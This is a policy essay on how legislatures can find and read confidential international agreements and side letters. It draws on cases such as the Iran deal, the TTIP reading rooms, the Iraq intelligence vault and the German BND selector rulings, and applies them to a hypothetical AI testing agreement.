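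Congress knew which documents it lacked when it reviewed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. On the day negotiators concluded the deal, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, signed a road map for resolving questions about Iran's past nuclear work. The road map referred to two separate arrangements, one about the military site at Parchin, and the agency kept both confidential. Earlier that year, Congress had passed a law requiring the president to submit any nuclear deal with Iran together with its side agreements. Members asked for the two texts, but the Obama administration said it did not have them and offered closed briefings on their contents.

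The United States was not a party to either arrangement, so a duty to report American agreements would probably not have covered them. The 2015 law was broader and included related agreements between Iran and others, but the executive could not give Congress a document it had never received. Congress would have needed the negotiators to secure access to the texts before they closed the deal. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it left testing details to an international institute. The institute might agree on a confidential protocol with each country, and State A's legislators would see the main agreement but not State B's protocol.

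Hollis reports that in 2026 the Trump administration sent Congress a new memorandum of understanding with Iran without making clear whether it was doing so under the 2015 law or the Case-Zablocki Act. The choice of law affects which accompanying papers Congress can demand.

The third case comes from AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In August 2024 the three governments signed an agreement on sharing nuclear propulsion technology for Australian submarines. President Biden mentioned a related non-binding understanding, with further political commitments, in his letter sending the agreement to Congress. The governments published the agreement but not the understanding.

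Overseers in all three countries could at least ask for this document by name, which the senators of 1969 could not do with agreements they had not yet discovered. Australian legislators could also learn from an American letter that their own government had made additional commitments. One sentence in a public document revealed that the understanding existed without revealing its content. Governments could do the same for a confidential AI annex with little risk to security, unless the annex's existence was itself secret.

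### Remedies

A nil return is a signed statement that an agency has nothing to report. Without one, an overseer who receives no report cannot tell whether there was nothing to report or the agency left something out. With one, the overseer has an answer from a named official. Suppose that the industry ministry of State A had signed the undisclosed letter that lets State B stop testing its models on a month's notice. An official completing the annual form would have to declare the letter or sign a false statement. The requirement would lead forgetful agencies to search their files and make deliberate concealment riskier. The State Department was wary of the word "attest" because of its legal significance, but that significance is part of what would make a nil return useful.

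An official can sign a nil return in good faith and still be wrong. A colleague may have kept the letter in another office, or the ministry's lawyers may have decided it was too minor to count. To reveal the second kind of mistake, the agency would have to list on the form the instruments it had decided not to report, with the partner, date and subject of each.

The US Defense Department's list could run to thousands of entries, but overseers would not have to read them all. If one in a hundred were significant, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one significant entry. But the Act has an exclusion for defence and intelligence, so Congress would need to change the law or get the executive's cooperation before taking the sample.

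In a numbered register, an omission shows up as a gap if officials assign the numbers early enough. The State Department already numbers the items in its monthly reports to Congress, but an agreement that never enters a report never gets a number and so leaves no gap. The department would have to assign the number before anyone knew whether the result would be embarrassing.

Under the State Department's Circular 175 procedure, an agency must submit a draft text and its legal basis before it receives authority to negotiate and conclude a binding agreement. The department could number each authorisation at that point and give Congress the list. A committee could then ask about any number on the list and learn whether the parties had signed the agreement, dropped it or were still negotiating.

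Non-binding instruments require no such authorisation, so their numbering would have to begin in each agency's own files, and an official could more easily avoid opening a file. Numbers also help only if the department uses them consistently. It currently publishes the texts of binding agreements under one series and their legal authorities under another, and GAO found that readers could not reliably match the two. Cryptographic methods can make it hard to alter a register unnoticed, but they cannot ensure that officials enter every agreement in it.

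If senior officials deliberately keep an agreement out of the official records, the overseer may have to rely on someone who worked on it to report it. The reporting channel that Congress ordered in 2022 would be of limited help. It is for State Department personnel, whereas Treasury officials handled much of the AI diplomacy with China. GAO also describes it as a way to bring concerns to the department's own leaders, who may have ordered the omission. A channel to an independent inspector or to cleared committee staff would bypass those leaders. Even then, a lack of reports would be weak evidence that nothing is missing, because only a handful of people may know about a sensitive agreement and each of them would risk their career by reporting it.

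Comparing registers with the foreign partner gives the overseer a second list that its own government did not compile. It can also give a rough estimate of how many agreements are missing from both. Suppose State A's register contains 40 agreements with State B, State B's contains 35 with State A, and 30 appear in both. Together they contain 45 different agreements. State A's register has 30 of the 35 on State B's list, or about 86 per cent. If it has the same share of all the agreements between them, the true total is about 47, and about two are missing from both registers. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

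The calculation assumes that the two governments' clerks make mistakes independently. If both governments agree to hide a side letter, both will leave it out, and the estimate will be too low. Differences in law will also produce false alarms, since one country may register a memorandum that the other considers too informal to register. The method works best when omissions are careless or when only one government wants secrecy. American legislators experienced something like the second situation in May 2026, when Beijing officially announced the AI dialogue before the White House did.

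The parties could also agree in the main text that no annex or side letter has any effect unless both enter it in a register open to their overseers. The Covenant of the League of Nations similarly declared that no treaty was binding until the League's secretariat had registered it. Under the milder rule in the United Nations Charter, the parties to an unregistered treaty cannot rely on it before a UN body. In 1994, in a case between Qatar and Bahrain, the International Court of Justice held that an agreement remains binding even if the parties register it late or not at all.

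A clause of this kind in an AI agreement could go further than the Charter, but it would have little force while both governments wanted the secret letter. Neither would complain that the other was honouring the letter, and they could later agree to waive the clause. Nor would the clause stop a non-binding understanding, which has no legal effect to lose. The clause would matter most after a change of government. If State A's new leaders found an unregistered letter in the files, they could disown it, and State B would lose whatever it had obtained. State B would therefore have its own reason to insist on registration before giving anything in return.

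## Secure reading rooms

Governments that let legislators read a confidential text often do so only in a secure reading room, a guarded room where readers may not copy documents or take them away. The government keeps control of every copy, and the legislator sees the actual wording instead of an official's summary. Parliaments have long used such rooms for defence and intelligence papers, and some now use them for trade negotiations. They would also suit the technical annex of an AI agreement.

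A secure reading room lets legislators read an agreement, but they may not understand it. A legislator might spend an hour reading the test methods in an AI agreement and still be unable to tell whether those methods would catch a dangerous model. If the rules also forbid asking an engineer, the visit does little to help the legislator judge the agreement. Even a legislator who understands the text may be unable to use that knowledge in a debate, a question to a minister or a conversation with an adviser.

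### A visit from start to finish

*Rules governing the treatment of confidential information by the European Parliament* (Council of the European Union, 2013) sets out the Parliament's rules of April 2013 in enough detail to follow a visit to a secure reading room step by step. The Council, where the member states' ministers meet, holds many of the documents that the Parliament wants to see.

A member first needs permission to read documents at the relevant level of secrecy. The EU has four levels, called Restricted, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Any member may read Restricted documents. A member without a security clearance can read Confidential documents after signing a solemn declaration not to disclose the contents. Secret and Top Secret documents normally require clearance, which depends on a background check by a national authority. The executive therefore has some influence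 over which of its overseers may read the most sensitive documents.

The member also needs permission to read the particular document. A separate agreement between the Parliament and the Council covers most classified documents outside foreign and security policy. The negotiators' text, the Council of the European Union's *Draft Interinstitutional Agreement between the European Parliament and the Council* (2012), requires the Council and a senior figure in the Parliament to agree in writing on who may read each document. They may give access to a whole committee, or only to its chair and the rapporteur, the member who drafts the Parliament's position.

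The member then books a visit by giving his or her name to the Parliament's Classified Information Unit, whose staff check the member's identity and permission. Phones and other devices stay outside. Normally only one reader may enter at a time, and an official stays in the room throughout. The reader may not take notes, photograph pages or contact anyone outside. Before the reader leaves, the official checks that the document is intact and complete. Cleaners may enter only while an official watches them.

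After the visit, the member must not disclose the contents to anyone who lacks access. Members who disclose them face penalties under the Parliament's rules of procedure, and staff face disciplinary action. Members with access to a document classified Confidential or lower may discuss it with one another at a closed meeting, but the minutes must not mention the discussion.

These precautions take time. If 40 committee members each wanted three hours alone with an annex, and the room opened for six hours a day, they would need 20 working days in total. The rules allow officials to admit several readers together when many requests arrive at once, but a committee facing an early vote would still have to plan its visits.

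### Rooms for two trade agreements

In 2015 the United States was negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among 12 countries. Members of Congress could read the draft in a soundproof room in the Capitol basement. They had to hand over their phones and leave any notes behind, according to WGBH (2015). Political Wire (2015), quoting the news site Politico, reported that members received the text one section at a time and could not discuss its details afterwards.

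At first, an official from the US Trade Representative's office, which was negotiating the agreement, sat with senators as they read. The office later no longer routinely sent someone, according to a correction by NPR (2015). The change mattered because a negotiator in the room could see which clauses a critic was studying and prepare a defence.

Aides could enter the reading room for the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) only if they held a security clearance and their member was present, according to The Nation's *Congress Is Sick of the Secrecy Around the TPP*. Senator Barbara Boxer complained that the text had nothing to do with defence, The Intercept reported in 2015. Members of 28 official trade advisory committees, including people from Apple and Walmart, had access without the same limits, according to another article in The Intercept. An AI agreement could produce a similar imbalance,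 because governments would probably ask AI developers to help design the tests. The developers' engineers might then know the annex far better than the legislators who have to approve its funding.

The restrictions on the Pacific agreement applied to a draft. According to The Nation, Congress was to receive the complete text without restriction before it voted. But a confidential annex on AI might stay in the reading room permanently, so legislators could never study it at their desks.

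*From Access to Documents to Consumption of Information* (Coremans, 2017) describes how the European Commission, the EU's executive, gradually widened access to three classes of documents while it negotiated the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) with the United States. The most sensitive were the consolidated texts, which combined the European and American proposals for a chapter. At first, only a core group of European legislators could read these. By the end of 2015, every member of the European Parliament could read them in a secure room, and by spring 2016 national legislators could do the same in their own capitals.

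Coremans argues that the Commission had its own reasons to give the Parliament generous access. The Parliament could reject the finished agreement, as it had rejected an earlier one on counterfeit goods, so the Commission wanted to learn of objections early. The Parliament had also used this power to improve its access to Council documents. Rosén and Stie (2017), in *Not Worth the Net Worth?*, report that it refused consent to two international agreements, citing missing information, before the Council accepted the new arrangement on classified documents. An overseer that has a right to be informed about an agreement but no power to reject it has much less leverage to obtain such access.

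Germany opened its TTIP reading room in the economics ministry on 1 February 2016. Techdirt's *A Tiny Cell With An Omnipresent Guard, Visitors Just Twice A Day* (2016) described it as an attempt to calm anger among German politicians, who had not been able to see the consolidated texts until then. Deutscher Bundestag's *TTIP* (2016) contains the written answer from May in which the government told Green members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, how the room worked.

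Members could bring their own papers, put technical questions to ministry staff and ask for an interpreter. The texts showed which side had proposed each passage, and revised versions began with notes on the changes. Earlier versions stayed in the room for comparison. But the Greens complained that they could not bring their own staff, as European legislators could, and some Green members had sued over this at the EU's General Court in April. Members also could not discuss what they had read with assistants or outside experts.

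| | European Parliament, general rules | German economics ministry, 2016 | US Capitol, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Members admitted to the particular document | All members of the Bundestag, and state government representatives | All members of Congress |
| Legislators' staff | Named in advance, with clearance for Confidential and above | Excluded | Cleared aides, only with their member |
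| Notes and papers | No notes | Readers could bring their own papers | Notes had to stay in the room |
| Discussion afterwards | In closed meetings with others who have access | Not with staff, experts or the public | Not of the details |

Britain planned to open a TTIP room for members of both Houses of Parliament and for civil servants in time for the July 2016 negotiating round, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*.

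The German answer also shows how much can be missing from a reading room. The negotiators had produced consolidated texts for 17 chapters by late April, but the member states had not yet received two of them. The room held no consolidated version of any annex. The Greens asked whether the government could rule out written or oral understandings that did not appear in the texts. The government replied only that the texts and the Commission's reports recorded the state of the talks at the time of writing.

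European governments still disagree with the Parliament about its access to classified information. The Council of the European Union objected in writing to parts of a revised agreement between the Parliament and the Commission, including those on sending classified information to the Parliament. The Parliament later approved the agreement in March 2026, as the European Parliament's *A new agreement for relations between Parliament and the Commission* reports, and the Parliament and the Commission signed it in April. The Commission must explain to the Parliament as early as possible why it intends to apply an international agreement provisionally (European Commission, 2026).

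### How many legislators read

Few figures on visits to secure reading rooms are public. In June 2015, a reporter for The Intercept asked the two security offices that supervised access to the draft Pacific trade agreement who had come to see it, and neither would answer. Senator Sherrod Brown bet that none of his colleagues had read the whole draft, and admitted that he had not finished it either. His doubts are understandable, because a 500-page draft takes 25 hours to read at three minutes a page, and a reader who has to leave any notes behind may have to start again on the next visit.

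In autumn 2002, while Congress debated war with Iraq, copies of a 92-page intelligence assessment of Iraq's weapons were kept in two guarded vaults on Capitol Hill. Any member could read it in person, without staff. According to aides who looked after the document, no more than six senators and a handful of representatives read past the five-page summary (2004 Washington Post report, reproduced in OODA Loop, 2004).

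The American Spectator's *Intelligence Failure* also puts the number of senators at six, but traces it to a 2005 television interview with Senator Jay Rockefeller. Rockefeller may have been repeating the earlier figure, so his statement adds little support.

Senators themselves gave a higher number. Reporters for The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* contacted the 69 senators still in office who had voted on the war, along with former senators. Twenty-two, less than a quarter of the Senate, said they had read the assessment before the vote. The offices of 38 said their senator had not read it in full or could not recall, and 36 declined to comment or did not reply. Some of the 22 may have misremembered or been thinking of the summary, while the aides may have missed senators who read a copy elsewhere.

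The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the agencies had removed caveats when they prepared the public version of the assessment, as the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reported. Senators who relied on that version missed some important doubts that they could have read in the full text. The Senate authorised the war by 77 votes to 23, and nobody can say how many senators would have voted differently if they had read it.

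It is unclear how much the room itself discouraged them, since politicians also leave many long public reports unread. But busy legislators usually have an aide read a long document first and mark the pages that matter, and a senator who has to visit a vault alone cannot do that.

European legislators were more willing to attend briefings on TTIP. Coremans reports that the Parliament's group for monitoring trade with the United States met 10 times in 2015, and an average of 22 members attended. The other monitoring groups met three times on average, with about three members present. TTIP was unusually controversial, which probably explains much of the difference. Even so, the briefings had an advantage over the reading room because the EU's chief negotiator explained the text and answered questions before and after each round of negotiations.

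### Reading without an expert

Rosén and Stie interviewed 34 politicians and officials about European legislators' access to secret documents. One said that a reader who did not know the subject would be "completely lost". Legislators are mostly generalists and rely on staff to explain technical papers. In several of the rooms, they must read the hardest papers without their staff.

The problem is most severe under a 2002 agreement on security and defence documents, which gives access to only five members of the European Parliament. Their staff may attend the group's meetings but may not read the documents. The Parliament has therefore chosen experienced members, such as the former French general Philippe Morillon. Their experience helps them understand the documents, but Rosén and Stie warn that five people with similar backgrounds may overlook questions that other members would ask. A committee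 of former generals might read a clause on military AI very carefully but pay less attention to its cost or its effect on civilians.

The later agreement with the Council lets cleared staff read documents if a committee has named those staff in advance. Members without such staff told Rosén and Stie they were frustrated that they could not discuss what they had read with their assistants. They also found it hard to tell what a document had left out. Under the 2002 agreement, members must consult a classified list before they can ask for a document, and they cannot ask for documents they do not know exist.

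Germany's arrangement of keeping ministry experts on call gives legislators some of the help they need. An official who follows the negotiations can explain a technical term quickly and accurately. But that official works for the government the legislator is supposed to check, and is unlikely to volunteer that a clause is weak. Asking about a clause also reveals to the official that the legislator may criticize it.

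### What a reader can do afterwards

A legislator who has read a secret text can still vote on it, question officials in closed session and compare it with what ministers say in public. One of Rosén and Stie's interviewees valued being able to check whether information from other sources was correct. For an AI agreement, that could mean checking whether a minister had described a clause honestly.

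But reading secret documents can also make legislators less free to speak. A former member of the five-person committee compared its work to a "bad le Carré-novel", in which members gave up their phones and then received secret documents whose contents the press had already published. Members who had read the documents could not discuss the press reports as freely as other legislators, because they risked appearing to confirm a secret. A government could exploit this by inviting its sharpest critics into the room shortly before a debate.

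Voters, too, have little way of knowing what their representatives did with the information. Abazi (2016) argues that parliaments should leave some trace of closed oversight, such as a record of the documents they reviewed or minutes that describe the discussion in broad terms. Without any trace, outsiders can't tell whether a committee studied an agreement or never opened it.

Abazi also describes how reading rooms can come to be used for documents that the public may have a right to see. Four members of the European Parliament used the rules on public access to ask the EU's food safety agency for unpublished studies on whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. A successful request would have opened the studies to everyone, but the agency offered the four members a reading room instead. Abazi objects that the public-access rules don't provide for such rooms and that the studies' owners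 cannot veto publication. A foreign ministry might likewise offer legislators a private look at an AI agreement that it ought to publish, and count that as openness.

### Leaks and marked copies

Governments defend strict reading rooms mainly by citing the risk of leaks. On 2 May 2016, three months after the German room opened, Greenpeace Netherlands published 248 pages of consolidated TTIP texts without naming its source. By then negotiators, officials and legislators in several countries had some form of access, so the timing is weak evidence of who was responsible.

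The size of the leak is slightly more informative. At 248 pages, it was too long to memorise, so the source must have had copies or a way to make them. Officials who worked with the texts had better opportunities to get or make copies than a legislator reading under guard without a phone. This is only weak evidence that the source was not a legislator, since a legislator could have smuggled in a camera or obtained a copy from someone else.

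It would be hard to establish whether legislators or executive officials leak more in general. Investigators often fail to identify the source, and a simple count would mislead because many more officials than legislators usually handle a secret text. If 900 officials and 100 legislators had access, and officials were responsible for nine leaks and legislators for one, both groups would have leaked at the same rate. Some executive disclosures are also deliberate briefings, which a government may not count as leaks.

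Officials can deter leaks by making each copy slightly different. Coremans notes that European legislators received some TTIP papers as individually watermarked copies. A watermark may be a reader's name printed across every page or a less visible mark, such as a small change in spacing. If ten places in a document can each have narrow or wide spacing, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible versions, which would have been enough for all 751 members the European Parliament then had. If a photograph of a page appears in the press, officials can compare its spacing with their records to identify the copy.

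These marks are easy to defeat. Greenpeace said the documents it received had features that could identify individual copies, so it retyped the texts before publishing them. Retyping destroys any mark in the spacing or layout, but it also makes the leak less convincing, because readers have to trust that the typist copied everything correctly.

Officials could hide identifying marks in the wording, for example by writing "large" in one copy and "big" in another, and these differences would survive retyping. But an overseer needs the exact words the parties agreed on, and changing a word in a legal text may change an obligation. Even a perfect mark identifies only the copy that leaked, not whether its recipient was careless, was robbed or passed it on deliberately. If all readers use the same copy in a reading room, officials cannot use the mark to identify who leaked it and must rely on the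 visitors' log. Marks also cannot help officials trace a legislator who describes a clause to a journalist.

### Reading the technical annex

Suppose a legislator in State A is allowed three hours with the confidential annex to the invented agreement with State B. The annex contains the test methods and the list of 40 data centres. The legislator has no technical training and no expert staff.

By reading the annex carefully, the legislator could see whether it is signed and dated, whether it refers to other documents and whether either state can leave on short notice. The legislator could also count the sites and check whether the minister's announced figure of "about 40" was true. Anyone who had worked on legislation would probably notice a clause that let State B postpone every test indefinitely.

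The definition of "large" would be harder. Suppose the annex requires the states to declare any data centre that draws more than 100 megawatts on average over a year. A site that peaks at 120 megawatts but averages 70 per cent of that would average 84 megawatts, so State B would not have to declare it. A lawyer might notice the word "average" without realising how many sites it excludes. The connection would be even easier to miss if the definition and the list of sites were in different sections and the room handed out one section at a time.

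The test methods could mislead a lay reader more seriously. For example, a rule that a model passes only if it gives no dangerous answers to 50 test questions may look strict, but a model that gives a dangerous answer one time in a hundred would still pass about 60 per cent of the time, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times is about 0.6. With 300 questions, it would pass only about 5 per cent of the time. A statistician could explain this in a few minutes, but the legislator is not allowed to describe the rule to one.

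A legislator who could not bring the satellite image of a forty-first site into the room, and had memorised nothing, would struggle to compare it with the list of 40 names and addresses. Under the German rule on papers, the legislator could lay the image beside the list and see at once that the site was missing, though not why.

### Changes that would help

The most useful change would be to admit expert readers who work for the legislature. Two engineers with security clearance could serve a committee of 40, and they would add far fewer potential leakers than one aide for each member. The engineers could read the annex first and write a guide that marks its weak points and stays in the room. Members of every party should have a say in choosing the engineers, because a minority that distrusts them would gain little from their guide.

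Staff often can't get access because of details such as clearance requirements. In June 2015, the American congressman Lloyd Doggett proposed that staff should never need a higher clearance to read a trade text than its classification required. Doggett (2015) also proposed that Congress should receive texts no later than the foreign governments in the negotiations. If those governments already have a document, the reason for keeping it from legislators cannot be to hide it from the other side, though an executive may still want to hide its concessions at home.

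The rules on note-taking are a reasonable place to compromise. A total ban forces readers to rely on memory, which is poor for numbers and exact wording. Officials could store each member's notes in a sealed folder in the room, so the member could pick them up again on the next visit and compare a new draft with an old one. Officials would need to assure the member that none of them would open the folder, since notes show what the member suspects. Readers should also be able to see the whole text at once and to bring papers in, subject to a search on the way out.

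Parliaments could publish how many members visited the room and for how long, without revealing what they read. If the US Senate had done this in 2002, the public would have known before the Iraq war vote how few senators had read the classified intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Some members would make token visits, so the figures would show attendance rather than understanding. Publishing names would put more pressure on members to read, but it could also help foreign intelligence services identify whom to approach.

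The duty of silence needs a clear exception for information that is already public. The exception could let legislators discuss a press report as long as they did not confirm that it matched the secret text. This condition would be hard to follow in practice, because reporters would ask whether the report was accurate, and a refusal to answer might seem like confirmation. But an explicit rule would at least protect legislators who repeat what they could have said before entering the room.

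State A's legislature could not make all these changes alone, because State B supplied part of the annex and might object to additional readers, even engineers who had passed every security check.

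## When the foreign partner must consent

State B could base its objection on originator control (intelligence officers call it the third-party rule), which lets whoever supplied secret information decide who else may see it. State A may not pass on what State B sends, or use it for a new purpose, until State B agrees.

Governments usually accept this rule in a general agreement on protecting classified information, made before they exchange anything sensitive. Such an agreement typically matches one side's secrecy levels to the other's, sets out how each must store the other's papers, and forbids either side from releasing them to outsiders without the other's consent. The EU and NATO have had one since 2003. A later agreement on testing AI models need only say that the general agreement applies, so a legislator who reads only the testing agreement could easily miss that the partner has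 a say in who can read it.

The originator of a piece of intelligence is usually clear. If State B's satellite photographs a missile site, State B is the originator. But two governments write an international agreement together, so either can claim to be the originator of the whole text. Each may then claim a veto over what the other's legislature reads, even though its officials do not answer to the voters who elected that legislature.

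A government that would rather not show the text could also privately ask its foreign partner to object, then tell its own legislators that it had no choice. An overseer who hears that the partner has refused should therefore ask to see the request for consent and the reply.

The veto would cover less if officials separated the parts of a document by origin. Suppose 22 of the 40 data centres in the confidential annex are in State A and 18 are in State B. State A could show its legislators the 22 entries without State B's consent. But the satellite image showed a forty-first site in State B, and the overseer would need the 18 entries that State B controls to check it.

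### The argument for the rule

The argument for applying originator control to overseers has three premises. First, partners share secrets only if they control who reads them next. Second, they stop sharing if a recipient breaks this rule. Third, an overseer counts as a third party, so showing a document to a legislator without the partner's consent breaks the rule.

A partner has good reasons to want control over who else reads its information. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights explains in *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation* that the rule protects sources and keeps analysts from mistaking a repeated report for independent confirmation. If State B told two allies about a hidden data centre and both told State D, analysts there might think they had two independent reports. This mistake arises when intelligence services pass reports to one another, so a legislator who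 reads a report in a guarded room does not make it more likely, though the legislator could still leak a source's name.

An agreement also differs from a stream of intelligence in that both sides already have the text. State B can't keep the annex from State A and still expect State A to comply with it. It can only withhold what it hasn't yet supplied, such as next year's test results or an updated list of sites.

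Whether State B would stop supplying these after a breach depends on what it would lose. If it received State A's site list and test results in return, ending the exchange would hurt it too, so it might only send less detail. It would probably react more strongly to a newspaper leak than to a cleared legislator reading the annex under guard. Any threat it makes beforehand is partly a bargaining move, but ministers can't find out whether it is bluffing without risking the exchange, and legislators usually have to rely on the ministers' estimate.

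The weakest premise is that an overseer counts as a third party. According to the Agency for Fundamental Rights, Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden do not regard their intelligence oversight bodies as third parties. Overseers there accept that the services must exchange information regularly, and in return the overseers get full access to it. Foreign services still cooperate with all three countries, so they evidently tolerate the practice to some extent. It is harder to know whether they hold anything back because of it.

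Who counts as a third party also depends on who made the agreement. If it is between two states, a legislature has a good claim not to be a third party, because it is part of one of those states, but if it is between two intelligence agencies, even the foreign ministry might be one. Under the Case-Zablocki Act, Congress receives the texts of binding agreements, even classified ones, so an American negotiator should warn the partner of this before signing.

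### The American search terms in Germany

The best-documented dispute over the rule concerns Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND. It searched data from an internet hub using selectors, which are search terms such as email addresses, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied. The BND was supposed to filter out selectors that would harm German interests.

In the summer of 2013, the press reported that the joint work had affected EU offices and people in Germany. In March 2014, the Bundestag set up a committee of inquiry to find out whether the NSA had spied, or tried to spy, on German and European targets. The committee asked the government for the search terms.

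According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 13 October 2016* (2016), the government asked the United States for consent but did not get it, because the United States considered the committee a third party. On 17 June 2015 the government refused in writing to hand over the lists. It did give the committee the two agreements behind the cooperation (a confidentiality agreement and a memorandum on the joint project) and discussed their meaning with members several times. The committee could therefore read what the two services had agreed, but not the information one had supplied to the other.

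Instead of giving the committee the lists, the government offered an expert who would read them and report back. According to the court, the committee appointed him on the government's proposal. The expert was Kurt Graulich, a former judge of the Federal Administrative Court. In an interview in *Zur Bedeutung des nationalen Schutzregimes für transnationale Kooperationen des BND*, Will put it to Graulich that the government had appointed and paid him against the opposition's wishes. Graulich replied that the committee's majority, drawn from the governing parties, had found the arrangement appropriate.

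The committee wrote a questionnaire for Graulich and agreed with him on the criteria for his report. He spent about four months on the lists and finished in October 2015. The BND had rejected almost 40,000 search terms, and Graulich reported how many were aimed at each kind of target, including German embassies abroad, EU institutions, government offices in EU member states, and members of European governments and parliaments. He also described the terms' types and technical structure but did not name the people or offices concerned.

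The report answered the committee's main question: the NSA had evidently supplied terms aimed at German and European targets. But members could not check how Graulich had sorted the terms, or ask a particular embassy whether it had noticed anything. He examined terms that the BND had rejected or found suspicious, so his figures would miss any improper terms that the service had overlooked. In July 2015, before Graulich had finished, Peters asked in *Der Sonderermittler zum NSA-Untersuchungsausschuss* (2015) whether the special investigator was a "Mogelpackung", a package that holds less than it promises.

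Graulich's closeness to the government made him a weaker substitute for the committee, but it probably also made the arrangement possible. The United States had expressly objected to the committee, whereas the government could present an expert it had hired as a reader on its own side.

### Why the committee lost

The Left and the Greens, then in opposition, sued the government in the Constitutional Court in September 2015. They held too few seats to have their own rights of inquiry, but the court let them sue on behalf of the Bundestag. It ruled against them in a decision made public on 15 November 2016, as DW's *Court rules out access to NSA's 'selectors' list* (2016) reported.

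The judges accepted much of the opposition's case. They held that the committee's right to evidence covered the lists in principle, and that Graulich's report had not satisfied that right because he was not an auxiliary of the committee. They also held that a promise to a foreign government could not by itself limit the right, because the constitution ranks above international obligations. The government could not treat the Bundestag as an outsider either, because the two share responsibility for the welfare of the state.

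The likely consequence of breaking the promise decided the case. The constitution requires the government to protect the country, and the judges accepted that it needed American intelligence to do so. The United States had already taken some steps and announced further consequences if the government handed over the lists. The judges left the forecast of harm largely to the government, because courts give it wide discretion in foreign policy. They also let the supplier of the information decide who counts as a third party.

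The court then weighed this harm against what the committee would gain from seeing the lists. Members already knew how the cooperation worked and had learned from Graulich what kinds of target the NSA had chosen. The judges thought the names of the targets were mainly of general political interest and not essential for oversight. They therefore found that the government's interest in secrecy outweighed the committee's right to the lists.

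Under the decision, a foreign government's threat to retaliate can override the Bundestag's right to evidence, but its legal right to secrecy cannot. A partner that threatens severe consequences may therefore get more protection from German courts than one that relies only on the agreement. The judges rejected the argument that Germany should change or end cooperation that escapes parliamentary control, because Germany might lose essential intelligence for a long time.

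German lawyers disagreed about the ruling. Verfassungsblog's *Selektoren-Urteil des BVerfG* (2016) argued that the court had diminished parliament by treating the executive's capacity for action as a constitutional principle in its own right. Three days later, Verfassungsblog's *Selektoren-Beschluss des BVerfG* (2016) defended the decision, arguing that those who want stronger control of the intelligence services should win a majority for it. Winning a majority is a reasonable way to change the law, but committees of inquiry exist partly so that a minority can investigate a government the majority supports.

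The ruling gives a government better grounds for withholding the addresses of State B's data centres than for withholding the terms of the AI agreement. The German committee had read the agreements, and the judges counted the government's openness about the cooperation in its favour. A legislature that had not seen the agreement would lack something much more important than a list of names. The addresses could still be essential if legislators needed to check whether State B had declared a particular site.

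Two related cases show how much access depended on the American veto and on which body was asking. The G 10 Commission, which reviews surveillance that interferes with the privacy of communications, also asked for the lists of filtered terms and was refused. The Federal Constitutional Court did not decide whether the commission should have seen them, because it found that the commission was not the kind of body that could bring such a case. By contrast, in October 2015 the government disclosed that the BND had used its own search terms, which no foreign partner had supplied, against EU and NATO countries. The Bundestag's intelligence control panel, the PKGr, investigated those terms itself. It wrote a top-secret report in February 2016 and a less detailed version for publication.

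### The German ruling of 2020

The Federal Constitutional Court took a firmer line on the third-party rule in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020), on the BND's surveillance of foreigners abroad. It held that such surveillance requires comprehensive independent oversight, which the third-party rule must not obstruct. The existing overseers, an independent review body and the data protection commissioner, lacked the necessary powers. The court gave the legislature until the end of 2021 to pass a new law.

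It also found that the law did not do enough to make the BND check search terms from foreign partners. The BND would need at least some information from the partner about those terms and would have to examine random samples by hand where necessary.

The 2020 judgment dealt with independent bodies that protect the people under surveillance, and it did not give the committee of inquiry the lists it had been denied in 2016. A foreign service may find such bodies easier to accept than a committee of rival politicians. But a German government can hardly secure unobstructed oversight if it lets every partner define the overseers as outsiders, so it has to settle their status with the partner before the exchange begins.

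### What the in 't Veld judgment decided

In *Council v In 't Veld* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice was less willing to assume that disclosure would harm foreign relations. In July 2009 Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, asked to see an opinion by the Council's lawyers. The opinion discussed which EU powers the Council could use to negotiate a planned agreement to give the US Treasury data on bank transfers for tracing terrorist funds.

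The Council released only part of the opinion. It argued that releasing the rest would reveal the EU's position to the Americans, weaken the EU in the negotiations and damage trust between the two sides. A lower court annulled part of this refusal in 2012, and the Court of Justice dismissed the Council's appeal on 3 July 2014.

Under the judgment, an EU institution that withholds a document to protect international relations must explain how disclosure could "specifically and actually" harm them. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not just hypothetical. The Council had not shown such a risk for the analysis of the EU's legal powers, particularly since the Parliament had already made the disagreement about those powers public. But the Council could withhold passages on the content of the planned agreement and on the EU's negotiating aims.

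Peers (2014) thought the judgment significantly increased public access to legal advice. In a leaked paper described by Access Info Europe (2014), the Council's secretariat concluded that institutions were finding it increasingly difficult to show that releasing a particular document would do specific harm.

The case was about public access, however, not about what legislators may read. In 't Veld told the court that, as a member of the Parliament, she had already seen the opinion before the Council refused her request. She wanted it made public. A legislator who has seen a confidential AI agreement in a secure reading room might bring a similar claim in order to discuss it openly, though passages on the agreement's content would be the hardest to obtain.

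The judgment also leaves open what happens when a foreign government objects, because the opinion was the Council's own document and the judges did not have to consider an American refusal. If Washington had threatened in writing to end the talks, the Council could have cited a much more specific harm, and the court would still have given it wide discretion. Under a separate provision of the EU's rules on public access, an institution may release sensitive documents only with the consent of the originator, whether inside or outside the EU. Sensitive documents are broadly those on security or defence that are classified Confidential or higher.

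The judgment is therefore most useful against an executive that cites a foreign partner's views without asking for them. The German court imposed a similar duty to give reasons. It found the government's written refusal too vague on its own, and accepted it only because officials had already explained the American position to the committee in detail.

### Naming the readers in the agreement

State A has more leverage before it signs than afterwards. During negotiations, it can refuse to conclude an agreement that its legislature would not be allowed to read. Once the agreement is in force, State B loses little by refusing consent. The negotiators could avoid the problem by naming each side's overseers in the agreement as authorised readers, so that they would not count as third parties.

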